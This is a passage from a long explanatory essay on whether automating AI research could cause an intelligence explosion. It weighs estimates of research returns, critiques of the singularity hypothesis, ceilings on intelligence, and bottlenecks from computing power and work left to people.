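The speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β, so *r* alone doesn't determine it. If λ is 0.9 and β is 0.6, *r* is still 1.5, but with a first doubling of six months the model reaches infinity in 2.7 years instead of 3.9. If λ is 0.51 and β is 0.49, *r* is just above 1 and the model takes 36 years to reach infinity. Raising *r* from just below 1 to just above it therefore makes very little difference for a long time.

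An *r* above 1 doesn't cause an explosion in every technology, either. Tom Davidson estimated that *r* has been about 7 for computer hardware and about 5 for recent AI chips, yet chip progress did not explode. Better chips helped engineers but did not replace them, so the number of researchers didn't grow in step with the chips.

### Eth and Davidson's estimate

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) asked whether software progress could keep accelerating after AI had taken over AI research, even if the amount of hardware never grew. They give the example of an AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, its software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two such AIs.

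Suppose each AI writes one paper a month, the first doubling of efficiency takes one AI two papers, and each doubling also doubles the number of AIs writing papers. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second takes three papers, which two AIs write in a month and a half. The doublings keep getting faster, and efficiency would reach infinity eight months after the start. If each doubling instead takes three times as many papers as the last, the second takes six papers and three months, the third takes eighteen papers and four and a half months, and progress slows. The doublings get faster only if the number of papers needed grows less than twofold each time, because the number of AIs writing them doubles.

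To estimate *r* empirically, Eth and Davidson relied mainly on work by Epoch AI, which compared improvements in software with the growing number of researchers in each field.

| Software | What improved | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | Computing needed for training | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (AI that learns by trial and error) | Data needed for training | 1.6 |
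| Chess programs | Efficiency of the program | 0.8 |
| SAT solvers | Efficiency of the program | 3.5 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within given limits) | Efficiency of the program | 1.1 |

Image recognition is probably the most relevant of these to today's AI, and even there *r* could plausibly be from 0.8 to 2.4. The last three programs don't depend on neural networks. The reinforcement learning figure does, but it measures savings in data rather than computing power.

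Eth and Davidson then adjusted the estimates. Methods that improve a model after its main training, such as giving it better tools, might double *r*. Gains in ability not counted in efficiency figures might double it again. They therefore put *r* at about 1 to 4, then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had also benefited from rapidly growing computing power.

The two possible doublings are guesses, and the final range extends above and below 1 by the same factor, so it gives hardly any reason to favor acceleration over fading. The researchers therefore put the chance of a software-driven explosion at only 30 to 60 percent, assuming that hardware stays fixed and people don't prevent it.

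Even if *r* is below 1, so that each doubling of software takes longer than the last, progress could be very fast in the first year. Eth and Davidson consider a case where *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in less than a year. This could happen just as AI became good enough to do all AI research.

### How researchers measure *r*

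In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill repeated this kind of analysis for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research effort by the number of papers in each field and compared it with existing estimates of how fast software had improved. Their central estimates of *r* were between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models.

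The estimates are very uncertain. The 90 percent interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, so its low end is just above the threshold. Chan and colleagues report the other two intervals, which run from 0.73 to 2.09 and from 0.38 to 2.71.

Counting papers is a rough way to measure effort. Language models use a technique called residual connections that came largely from computer vision, so the work behind it doesn't appear in a count of language papers. But a count of all computer vision papers would include many that had nothing to do with language. The measure of progress is also weak, because Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement for each field and had to assume that progress was steady.

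Another problem is that software and computing power improved together. The Transformer, for example, improves large training runs much more than small ones. Someone who credits the whole gain to software will overestimate what researchers could achieve without more computing power. Chan and colleagues expect this confusion to bias estimates of *r* upward, but most estimates also leave out improvements made after the main training, which has the opposite effect.

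Ho and Whitfill also estimated *r* from OpenAI's spending and staffing instead of counts of papers. From 2022 to 2025, the company's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software for language models became about three times as efficient each year. They gave computing power a weight of about two thirds, roughly its share of research costs, and staff the other third. By that measure, research input grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than efficiency, which makes *r* about 0.96.

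This figure leaves out the ideas OpenAI used from universities and other companies, where research probably grew more slowly. Including that work would raise *r*, perhaps above 1. But if a fixed supply of computing power also limits experiments, even the estimates from paper counts could fall below 1. The evidence is too weak to show whether *r* for AI research is above or below 1, though the central estimates from paper counts for today's kind of AI are all above it.

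### A tenfold speedup in a year and a half

In their September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues used these estimates to calculate that AI progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, if *r* stayed at 1.2 to 1.9 and nothing else held progress back. Their coauthors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop modern neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

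They averaged Ho and Whitfill's figures for the three fields, which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(−0.39), or 76 percent, as long as the last, so the growth rate rises by 31 percent. A tenfold rise in the growth rate takes about 8.5 doublings, since 1.31^8.5 is roughly 10. They estimate that efficiency currently doubles in 4.5 months, and used that for the first doubling. All 8.5 doublings would then take about 17 months, after which a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

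The arithmetic is right, but the value of λ is odd. If λ stands for duplicated effort, it can't be above 1. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, so researchers would help each other much more than they duplicated each other's work. One possible explanation is that real research effort grew faster than the number of papers, which would make each paper seem to contribute more than it did. If we lower λ to 1 and keep its ratio to β the same, the tenfold speedup takes about 23 months instead of 17.

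The starting pace matters more. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that the training needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. This means training efficiency doubled about every nine months, and starting from that pace would stretch the 17 months to almost three years. They add that a fuller measure would include other improvements in what models can do.

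But full automation could also make the starting pace much faster, because millions of artificial researchers would join the thousands of people who now do the work. Eth and Davidson guessed that the first doubling might take a month. With the values of λ and β that Chan and colleagues use, progress would then become ten times faster than that initial pace within four months.

Software would have to become about 360 times as efficient during the speedup. This doesn't seem impossible, since MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated a far larger gap between AI training and human learning. But the model's curve reaches infinity after 19 months, two months after the tenfold speedup, so the calculation uses the equation quite close to the point where it must fail.

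All the figures for the time needed assume that *r* is above 1. At the lower end of Ho and Whitfill's range for computer vision or reinforcement learning, progress never speeds up. The estimates are also not fully independent, because Eth and Davidson both coauthored the September paper and most of the numbers are based on similar comparisons of software progress with counts of papers or researchers.

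### Stretching the equation

Economists developed Jones's equation for economies where the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. An intelligence explosion would multiply the number of researchers many times within months. In the equation, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. With λ = 0.6, a million times as many researchers would make progress about 4,000 times as fast.

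Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible. More researchers help only if they can divide the work into useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. Some discoveries have to wait for others, and experiments take time to run. So λ might be close to its measured value for a team of thousands and close to zero for a team of billions. Epoch AI still expects that automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion.

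### When hardware improves too

The assumption of fixed computing power makes acceleration harder. If AI also helps design and produce chips, *C* grows along with *A*. As a simple illustration, if computing power grows in proportion to *A*^*c*, research labor is proportional to *A*^(1+*c*), and the exponent becomes 1 + λ(1 + *c*) − β. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.6, software progress fades if computing power is fixed, but accelerates if *c* is above ½.

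*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) develops a much more general model of this kind, in which progress in one area of research helps the others and a richer economy pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simulation based on trends in AI, where AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, the model reaches infinity within six years.

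That is much slower than Chan and colleagues' curve, but it shows that a software loop doesn't need to be strong enough to sustain acceleration by itself. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance that a loop could do so at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. Software can improve without new factories, though, so a software explosion could happen sooner.

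AI researchers in general seem less convinced. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, the median probability of explosive growth within two years of human-level AI was 20 percent, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*.

### More researchers or better ones

In the equation, better software increases the number of artificial researchers but not their intelligence. Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion, or a labor explosion. He thinks it may be a lower bound on what would happen, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent whenever that helped more.

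The usual estimates of *r* for AI don't quite match the equation either. They use the computing power or data needed to train a model, but the number of artificial researchers depends on the computing power needed to run one. Training and running efficiency may improve at similar rates. According to Eth and Davidson, OpenAI found that the efficiency of image recognition doubled about every 15 months for running a system and about every 16 months for training one. Nobody has shown that the rates are also similar for AI that does research.

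More efficient training can also produce a more capable model with the same amount of computing power. Chan and colleagues fit this into the equation by assuming that such an improvement adds to research in the same way as a proportional increase in the number of researchers, an assumption they call potentially questionable. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one, gains in capability may add far more to research than this, and the true *r* would be higher. But intelligence may also have grown much more slowly than efficiency, in which case an *r* based on intelligence would be lower.

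Cunningham and colleagues get around this problem by measuring capability directly, using Epoch AI's index of how well models do on many tests. They calculate that a one-point gain on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing power. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 percent, though they find the effect has been getting stronger. This approach doesn't require AI to do all the research, but it depends on how well the tests reflect the ability to do research.

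Even unlimited efficiency might not make AI better than people at everything. Ord notes that AI could stop improving at tasks whose answers computers can't check, however much computing power it had.

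## Diminishing returns and ceilings on intelligence

Jones's equation allows for ideas that get harder to find, but it doesn't show how much harder they will get. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* gives five reasons to doubt that AI's intelligence could grow as fast and for as long as the hypothesis requires. Most of them concern diminishing returns, which make each improvement harder than the last. A ceiling would instead stop improvement altogether.

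### The burden of proof

Thorstad starts from the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He calls a claim extraordinary if it is implausible before we look at the evidence for it, and he thinks the claim of sustained growth this fast clearly qualifies.

A commenter on *Summary*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about his paper, replied that the world economy has grown faster than exponentially over the long run, so further acceleration would not be extraordinary. But world economic growth stopped speeding up about half a century ago, so that pattern may already have ended. How surprising an explosion would be depends on which period of history we compare it with, and the more specific arguments are a better guide.

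### Fishing in an emptying pond

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish are caught first and those that remain are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced over forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one, though stricter testing rules probably explain part of the fall. Rich countries spent over 60 percent more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, but crop yields grew 15 percent more slowly, so each dollar produced about half as much growth.

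His main example is computer chips. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that sustaining Moore's law took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) puts the fall in productivity per researcher at about 6.8 percent a year.

Thorstad concedes that artificial researchers would find it easier to master existing knowledge, and the difficulty of doing so is one reason human research has slowed. But they would face the same shortage of easy discoveries as human researchers.

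He seems right about that, and most models of an explosion already assume it. The best reply is that progress can accelerate even as research productivity falls, if the number of researchers grows fast enough. Bloom and colleagues point out that transistor counts kept doubling every two years because growth in research effort made up for the fall in productivity. The commenter on *Summary* made the same point in response to a blog post by Thorstad, which had claimed that progress must slow down if each doubling is harder than the last.

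The chip figures strongly support this reply. The work needed for each doubling rose 18-fold over 43 years, or about 21 doublings, so each doubling took only about 14 percent more work than the one before. If each doubling had also doubled the number of chip researchers, each would have taken 1.14/2, or 57 percent, as long as the last, and progress would have accelerated sharply despite the same fall in productivity.

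That didn't happen because better chips don't replace chip designers. Better AI does add artificial researchers, but the estimates of *r* don't establish whether it adds enough.

### Bottlenecks, physics and test scores

Thorstad also argues that the slowest part of a process limits how fast the whole can go. If nine tenths of the work in a program becomes instant and the rest stays the same, the program runs only ten times faster. He concludes that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion, though the bottleneck in his example still allows a tenfold speedup.

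His physical constraints come mostly from chipmaking. Denser chips are harder to keep cool, new factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. These are good reasons to expect transistors to stop shrinking, but they don't limit how efficient software can become.

Thorstad's last of five reasons is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

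Whether growth in intelligence looks linear or exponential depends heavily on the units. In chess, every 400 rating points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so a steady gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds. Thorstad challenged defenders of the singularity hypothesis to name a plausible measure that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon is now a fairly good answer. But it doesn't show that AI's ability to improve AI has grown at the same rate, and an intelligence explosion depends on that.

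### Turing and the average human

Chalmers's proportionality thesis links gains in intelligence to gains in the ability to design it. To support the thesis, he compared Alan Turing with an average person. He argued that their design abilities differed relatively little, but that Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important.

Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the thesis would still hold after many rounds of improvement. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer. It isn't obvious that the gap in design ability was small, or that Turing's machines could design anything.

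These objections are convincing. In his 2012 reply to other critics, Chalmers had already admitted that he had no knockdown argument that superintelligence is possible. He also relayed a teacher's parody of the argument for an intelligence explosion. Suppose we train a "superteacher" who is better than any existing teacher at everything teachers do, including training teachers. The superteacher could then train even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects one, probably because a teacher who is 10 percent better doesn't produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and because there is a limit to how much human brains can learn.

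Unlike teachers, AI developers can change the learner itself and copy it. But the parody shows that Good's argument needs evidence about how much each generation improves the next. The economic models don't rely on Chalmers's thesis, because they require better AI only to add enough research, not to design proportionally more intelligent successors.

### Bostrom's eighteen months

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom wrote the speed of improvement as a fraction:

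rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design work that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how much of that work it takes to add one unit of intelligence. In one version of the model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months.

One can reproduce these figures as follows. Let the AI's intelligence *I* be 1 at the moment when it does as much of the design work as people do. The total work is then 1 + *I*. Let recalcitrance be 1/*I*, so that each unit gets easier to add as the AI improves. This gives

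d*I*/d*t* = *k* × (1 + *I*) × *I*

where *k* is such that people working alone would double *I* every 18 months.

Bostrom based his assumption of falling recalcitrance (that intelligence becomes easier to increase) on Moore's law. If roughly constant effort doubles a system's capacity every 18 months, each added unit of capacity must take less effort than the last. Thorstad replies that effort rose 18-fold, and that a chip's capacity is not intelligence.

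The second objection is much stronger than the first, as one can see by changing only the recalcitrance and keeping the same starting speed:

| Work needed to add one unit | First doubling | Thousandfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/*I* (Bostrom) | 7.5 months | 18 months |
| Falls more slowly, as the chip figures imply | 8 months | 23 months |
| Stays constant | 10.5 months | 13 years |
| Rises in proportion to *I* | 15 months | Over 2,000 years |

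Correcting for the growing research effort delays the thousandfold increase by only about five months. But if intelligence lags far behind capacity, as Thorstad believes, one of the lower rows may apply, in which case there is no explosion. Nobody knows which row is right for intelligence, and timing the first doubling wouldn't help much, since it takes between 7.5 and 15 months in every row.

Bostrom also gave more concrete reasons to expect easy gains. For example, a new AI could read the whole Library of Congress, or a programmer might find the one missing insight. Thorstad accepts that AI will gain from reading more, but he replies that humanity already has the Library of Congress and is not superintelligent. He sees no evidence that a single insight would be enough.

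Other philosophers have since defended parts of the hypothesis. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concludes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that AI could plausibly improve itself fast enough to matter for safety. This seems a fair response to Thorstad, whose arguments are strongest against growth that continues through many orders of magnitude.

### Growth that levels off

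Many things that grow quickly at first turn out to follow an S-curve. In the simplest version, the growth rate is the rate without any limit multiplied by 1 − *A*/*K*, where *A* is the current size and *K* is the ceiling. Growth is therefore 10 percent below the unlimited rate at a tenth of the ceiling, and 90 percent below it at nine tenths.

The 1960 model that predicted an infinite population shows how late the flattening can become visible. Its formula was roughly

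population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

and it reached infinity on November 13, 2026. In 1975 there were about 4 billion people, slightly more than the 3.6 billion the formula gives. In 2000 there were about 6.1 billion, compared with 6.9 billion in the formula. By 2020 the formula gave 27 billion, more than three times the real figure. So for forty years the model was a decent guide to population, though its conclusion was absurd.

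Population growth slowed because people chose to have fewer children, not because of a physical limit. As a result, a larger population no longer meant proportionally more births. An AI feedback loop could weaken in a similar way if companies stopped putting the gains back into research.

A reader of *Summary* asked why an intelligence explosion had to last. Thorstad answered that a short burst would resemble population growth from 1800 to 2000, which was impressive but not a sharp break in history. The reader replied that the break comes when people are no longer the most intelligent agents, however long growth then continues. Both arguments depend on how intelligent AI becomes before growth levels off.

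### Walsh's objections and Yampolskiy's answers

One of Walsh's strongest arguments against runaway growth is that being good at a task differs from being able to improve at it. By 2016, neural networks had become much better at recognizing speech, but this skill did nothing to help improve neural networks themselves. People also find it far easier to learn a new skill than to become better learners in general.

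Yampolskiy answers that superintelligence would by definition be better than people at everything, including AI research. But this assumes that AI becomes superintelligent, and he concedes that the objection is probably Walsh's strongest. The objection is weaker now than in 2016, because today's models can write programs and run experiments, which a speech recognizer could not do.

Like Chalmers, Walsh notes that an AI could improve itself forever and still improve very little overall if each gain is half the size of the last. Yampolskiy correctly replies that shrinking gains can also add up to infinity, as in the series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … But that series takes 12,367 steps to pass 10, which would take almost 34 years at one step a day. Shrinking gains produce an explosion only if the time per step also shrinks fast enough.

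Some limits apply no matter how intelligent a system is. Nothing travels faster than light, some problems are undecidable, and others take so long to solve that even exponentially faster computers would not help much. Walsh adds that complex systems can have their own limits. For example, people seem able to maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. He sees no reason to think human intelligence is near such a limit, but also little reason to think it is far below one.

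Yampolskiy thinks these limits may be too distant to matter, and he points out that superintelligence doesn't require solving unsolvable problems. This is a good answer to the argument from undecidable problems, since people can't solve those either, but it doesn't show where a limit on intelligence would lie.

### What could explode

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter distinguishes an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. He considers a society of artificial minds in a simulated world. If engineers run the whole simulation a thousand times faster, people outside see a thousand years of history go by in one, but the inhabitants notice no change and are no more intelligent. If engineers instead use the extra computing power to add inhabitants, the society may achieve more, but no individual becomes more intelligent. An individual gains only if it thinks faster than its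 surroundings change, because it can then think more before each decision.

Intelligence might also have a maximum. In tic-tac-toe, a player who never makes a mistake can't improve, however fast it thinks. Perfect play exists in chess too, but no computer could search every line, so programs can only get closer to it. Hutter's measure of intelligence runs from 0 to 1, and AIXI has the highest possible score.

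One could make such a measure unbounded by using 1/(1 − *I*), so that 0.9 becomes 10 and 0.999 becomes 1,000. Hutter doubts that this would describe a real explosion, because a chess program that goes from 0.998 to 0.999 has improved only slightly. But he adds that a tiny advantage can decide who wins, as a split second can in a race.

Hutter doubts that people are close to the maximum possible intelligence but can't rule it out. He is more confident that today's computers are so far from the limits set by physics that the world could change enormously before they reached them.

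### A floor under matrix multiplication

AI has recently helped establish one exact limit. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and AI models spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices. The ordinary method takes about *n*^3 multiplications for two matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns. In 1969 Volker Strassen split each matrix into four blocks and found a way to multiply the matrices with seven block multiplications instead of eight. Repeating this on ever smaller blocks lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81.

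Better methods brought the exponent down to 2.376 by 1990, but over the next 35 years people lowered it by only about 0.005. Then OpenAI's AI system got it below 2.258 in September 2026 and to 9/4, or 2.25, in October. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, reached 9/4 again with an explicit method. It computes *c* + 2 products of polynomials from only *c* multiplications, at the cost of making the polynomials slightly longer, and applies this trick many times over. The exponent can get as close as one likes to

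(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(*c* − 1)) / log(1 + 2/*c*)

which is 2.261 for *c* = 100 and 2.251 for *c* = 1,000, and approaches 9/4 as *c* grows.

*Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) proved that this kind of argument can't bring the exponent of matrix multiplication below 9/4, but left open whether another method could. On November 24, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that no method can, with the exponent formalized in the proof checker Lean. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that a faster method would allow certain networks that check a list for repeated words to be smaller than their minimum possible size.

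For 35 years, there seemed to be almost nothing left to discover in this area. AI then made a very large discovery and proved that there were no more to make. This is one striking case, but it shows that slow progress by people is weak evidence that little remains to be found.

The floor is hardly a limit in practice. The proof shows that multiplying two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices takes at least 500 million multiplications of individual numbers, while the ordinary method uses a trillion, or 2,000 times as many. The new methods can't close that gap because they save work only on absurdly large matrices. Pass calls his own algorithm "galactic". The floor also applies only to exact products of arbitrary matrices. AI developers can round the numbers, skip the ones that barely matter or design models that need fewer multiplications.

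### How high a ceiling would have to be

A ceiling on the intelligence of a single mind might matter little. Even if no AI could ever be cleverer than the best human researchers, a company could still run millions of copies of one at high speed. Chalmers imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years, and says it would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond a dog. The need to run experiments would limit such a being more than its intelligence would.

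A ceiling on the efficiency of AI software would have to be much higher. Chan and colleagues' figures, in which progress speeds up by 31 percent with each doubling of efficiency, allow a rough calculation. If we add the S-curve's factor 1 − *A*/*K* to their model and start from full automation of AI research, the fastest pace depends on the ceiling like this:

| Ceiling on software efficiency, compared with the start | Fastest growth rate, compared with the start |
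|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.2 times |
| 100 times | 2.7 times |
| 1,000 times | 6.5 times |
| 10,000 times | 16 times |

A ceiling at ten times the starting efficiency would prevent almost all acceleration. For progress to become ten times faster, the ceiling would have to be about 3,000 times the starting efficiency, and raising it further would make little difference to a speedup of this size. With a weaker feedback loop, the ceiling would have to be higher.

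The human brain gives some reason to think the real ceiling is above 3,000. If MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate of a 100,000-fold gap between AI training and human learning is roughly right, learning can be far more efficient than it is in today's AI, though evolution did some of the brain's learning in advance. Like other arguments from possibility, this doesn't show how quickly human or AI researchers could make software that efficient.

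## Computing power, unautomated work and the length of each cycle

Even if software could become thousands of times more efficient, the equation behind most estimates of an intelligence explosion leaves out much of what slows real research. It assumes that artificial researchers always have enough computers for their experiments, that people have no research left to do, and that each improvement immediately helps with the next.

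### Experiments need computers

AI researchers can rarely tell whether an idea will work just by thinking about it, so they train a model with it and measure the result. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for the final training of models it released. A million artificial researchers sharing those computers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

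How much this would slow them down depends on how well labor can replace computing power. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, which describes how companies respond to prices. When computing power becomes half as expensive compared with researchers, companies use twice as much of it per researcher if the elasticity is 1, four times as much if it is 2, and only 1.4 times as much if it is 0.5.

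With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, research output is the harmonic mean of labor *L* and computing power *C*:

output = 2/(1/*L* + 1/*C*)

If *L* and *C* both start at 1, output is also 1. As *L* grows without limit and *C* stays at 1, 1/*L* approaches 0 and output approaches 2, so even an unlimited number of researchers would only double output. With an elasticity of 1, output is √(*L* × *C*), so a million times as much labor produces a thousand times as much research.

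| Elasticity | Output with 2 times the labor | With 10 times | With a million times | With unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 1,000 | No limit |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 250,000 | No limit |

The rows are almost the same when labor doubles but very different when it grows a millionfold. Past data usually cover changes closer to a doubling, while an intelligence explosion would involve changes closer to a millionfold increase.

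Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what the elasticity means for software that improves itself on a fixed supply of computers. If the elasticity is above 1, the usual condition applies: progress accelerates when the returns to research, *r*, are above 1. If it is exactly 1, *r* must first be multiplied by labor's share. When labor and computing power have equal shares, an *r* of 1.5 falls to 0.75 and progress fades. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives computing power a share of two thirds, which would cut its central estimates of *r* from 1.2–1.9 to about 0.4–0.6. If the elasticity is below 1, progress can explode only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have started an explosion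 without AI's help.

### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu then tried to estimate the elasticity from data on OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper compared with researchers in those years, so they looked at how much more of it the companies used per employee. From 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they got an elasticity of 2.58. If this estimate is right, labor can easily replace computing power, and a shortage of computers would not stop an explosion.

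Their second version assumes that only experiments near the size of the largest models count. These experiments get more expensive as the models grow, even though computing power gets cheaper. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

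The two versions therefore lead to opposite conclusions, and they still disagreed after further checks. The estimates were 1.49 and −0.77 with data from 2020 onwards, and 2.30 and −0.01 with DeepMind's data alone. Another way of calculating the price of computing power lowered the first version's estimate to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call this qualitatively similar to their main result, but it is below the threshold of 1 and their main result is above it, although 0.89 is too close to 1 to be sure which side the true value is on.

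The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Using the wrong fraction wouldn't matter if the true one was constant, but nobody knows whether it was. In the second version, the assumption also means that every company could run the same number of large experiments every year, so the estimate is a poor guide to what happens when that number changes.

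Whitfill and Wu say it isn't obvious which version is right. Both also coauthored Cunningham and colleagues' 2026 paper, which calls the findings inconclusive.

### Whether better experiments can replace more computers

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replies to critics who had applied elasticities from the rest of the economy to AI research. An estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing, for example, implies that unlimited labor could speed up AI research only about sixfold. Forethought finds any limit below tenfold implausible. Unlimited numbers of brilliant researchers could run experiments on smaller models, an option with no equivalent in a washing machine factory. They could also design better experiments, stop the failures early and make every piece of software more efficient.

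Economic estimates also describe the effect of hiring more workers, not smarter ones. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, and their median answer was six times.

More efficient software should also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. A critic can answer that companies use these efficiency gains to train more powerful models, so an experiment near the size of the largest model still takes the same share of their computing power. Forethought replies that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computing power. The number of near-largest experiments the world could run has therefore fallen over the past decade, yet progress in algorithms did not slow down.

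This is strong evidence against an elasticity near zero, but it doesn't rule out 0.8, because the number of researchers also grew quickly over that decade and could have made up for the missing experiments. Forethought's best guess is between about 0.83 and 1. At those values, the shortage of computers would matter little at first and a great deal later. Forethought gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could increase effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year.

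Newer evidence suggests that some improvements to algorithms are useful only with more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study of the main training stage, which found that algorithms became 1.5 times as efficient each year for small models but 2.5 times for the largest. If developers stopped adding computers, they might find excellent methods that they could not use for lack of computing power. But developers may have found methods suited to large models because they planned to build large ones. With a fixed supply of computers, they would look for different methods. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues still called the evidence on computing power mixed.

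An experiment could help settle this. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing power, or, more cheaply, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice as much of either or both. A doubling is probably too small, since nobody can guess whether they would make 1.33 or 1.41 times as much progress. They also suggest using AI labor instead of human labor in the trial, which would make it practical to increase labor a hundredfold and so make the differences much easier to see.

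### The work left to people

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI learns to do 95 days of the work instantly. If only people can do the other five days of work, and they take as long as before, the project becomes 20 times faster. Improving AI's part of the work further can't make the project any faster. The largest possible speedup is 1 divided by the share of the work that takes as long as before, so it is 4 if that share is a quarter. *AI's most important number has never been measured* traces this rule, Amdahl's law, to a four-page 1967 paper about parallel processors.

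The speedup is well below the limit if AI still needs some time. If it does its 95 days of work ten times faster, the project takes 9.5 + 5 = 14.5 days and is only 6.9 times as fast.

AI companies have already run into this problem. Forward Future's *The bottleneck migrates* reports that Anthropic cites Amdahl's law because its Claude models produced so much code that human review became the bottleneck. Making projects bigger doesn't help in the model that *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) proposes, because human effort grows in proportion to the size of the task as long as a fixed share of the decisions needs human judgment.

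But the limit rises as AI does more of the work. The largest possible speedup doubles each time the human share halves, and it would be 100-fold if people did only 1 percent of the work.

The twentyfold limit also assumes that nothing can make up for a shortage of the remaining human work. *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, a discussion of AI forecasts, gives the counterexample of an AI that can't run experiments any faster but can partly compensate by choosing excellent ones. Tadepalli's model represents this with an elasticity of substitution between research tasks. With 5 percent of tasks left to people, the limit on research effort is 20 times the original if the elasticity is zero, 400 times if it is 0.5, and about 2,200 times at his central value of 0.61.

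For progress to keep accelerating at that central value, the human share has to shrink by more than 24 percent each time the total research done so far doubles. Tadepalli estimates that it shrinks by about 60 percent. He assumes that AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none longer, and that research tasks vary in length much as METR's do. He then calculates how much more of the work AI can do as METR's time horizon grows, counting only the growth from better software.

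He also simulated many combinations of plausible values. Automation was fast enough for an explosion in 85 percent of them, but the efficiency of AI software grew fast enough in only 56 percent. Both conditions held in 49 percent, though he warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. On these figures, slow growth in the number of artificial researchers each computer can run is more likely to prevent an explosion than tasks that AI can't do.

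The 60 percent could be wrong in either direction. The last human tasks may be hard for AI because they require judgment, not because they are long, in which case the human share would shrink more slowly than he estimates. But a company in a hurry might let AI do some of these tasks slightly worse than people would, and the share would then shrink faster. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so it can't show whether a shortage of it would stop an explosion first.

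### Rounds of improvement

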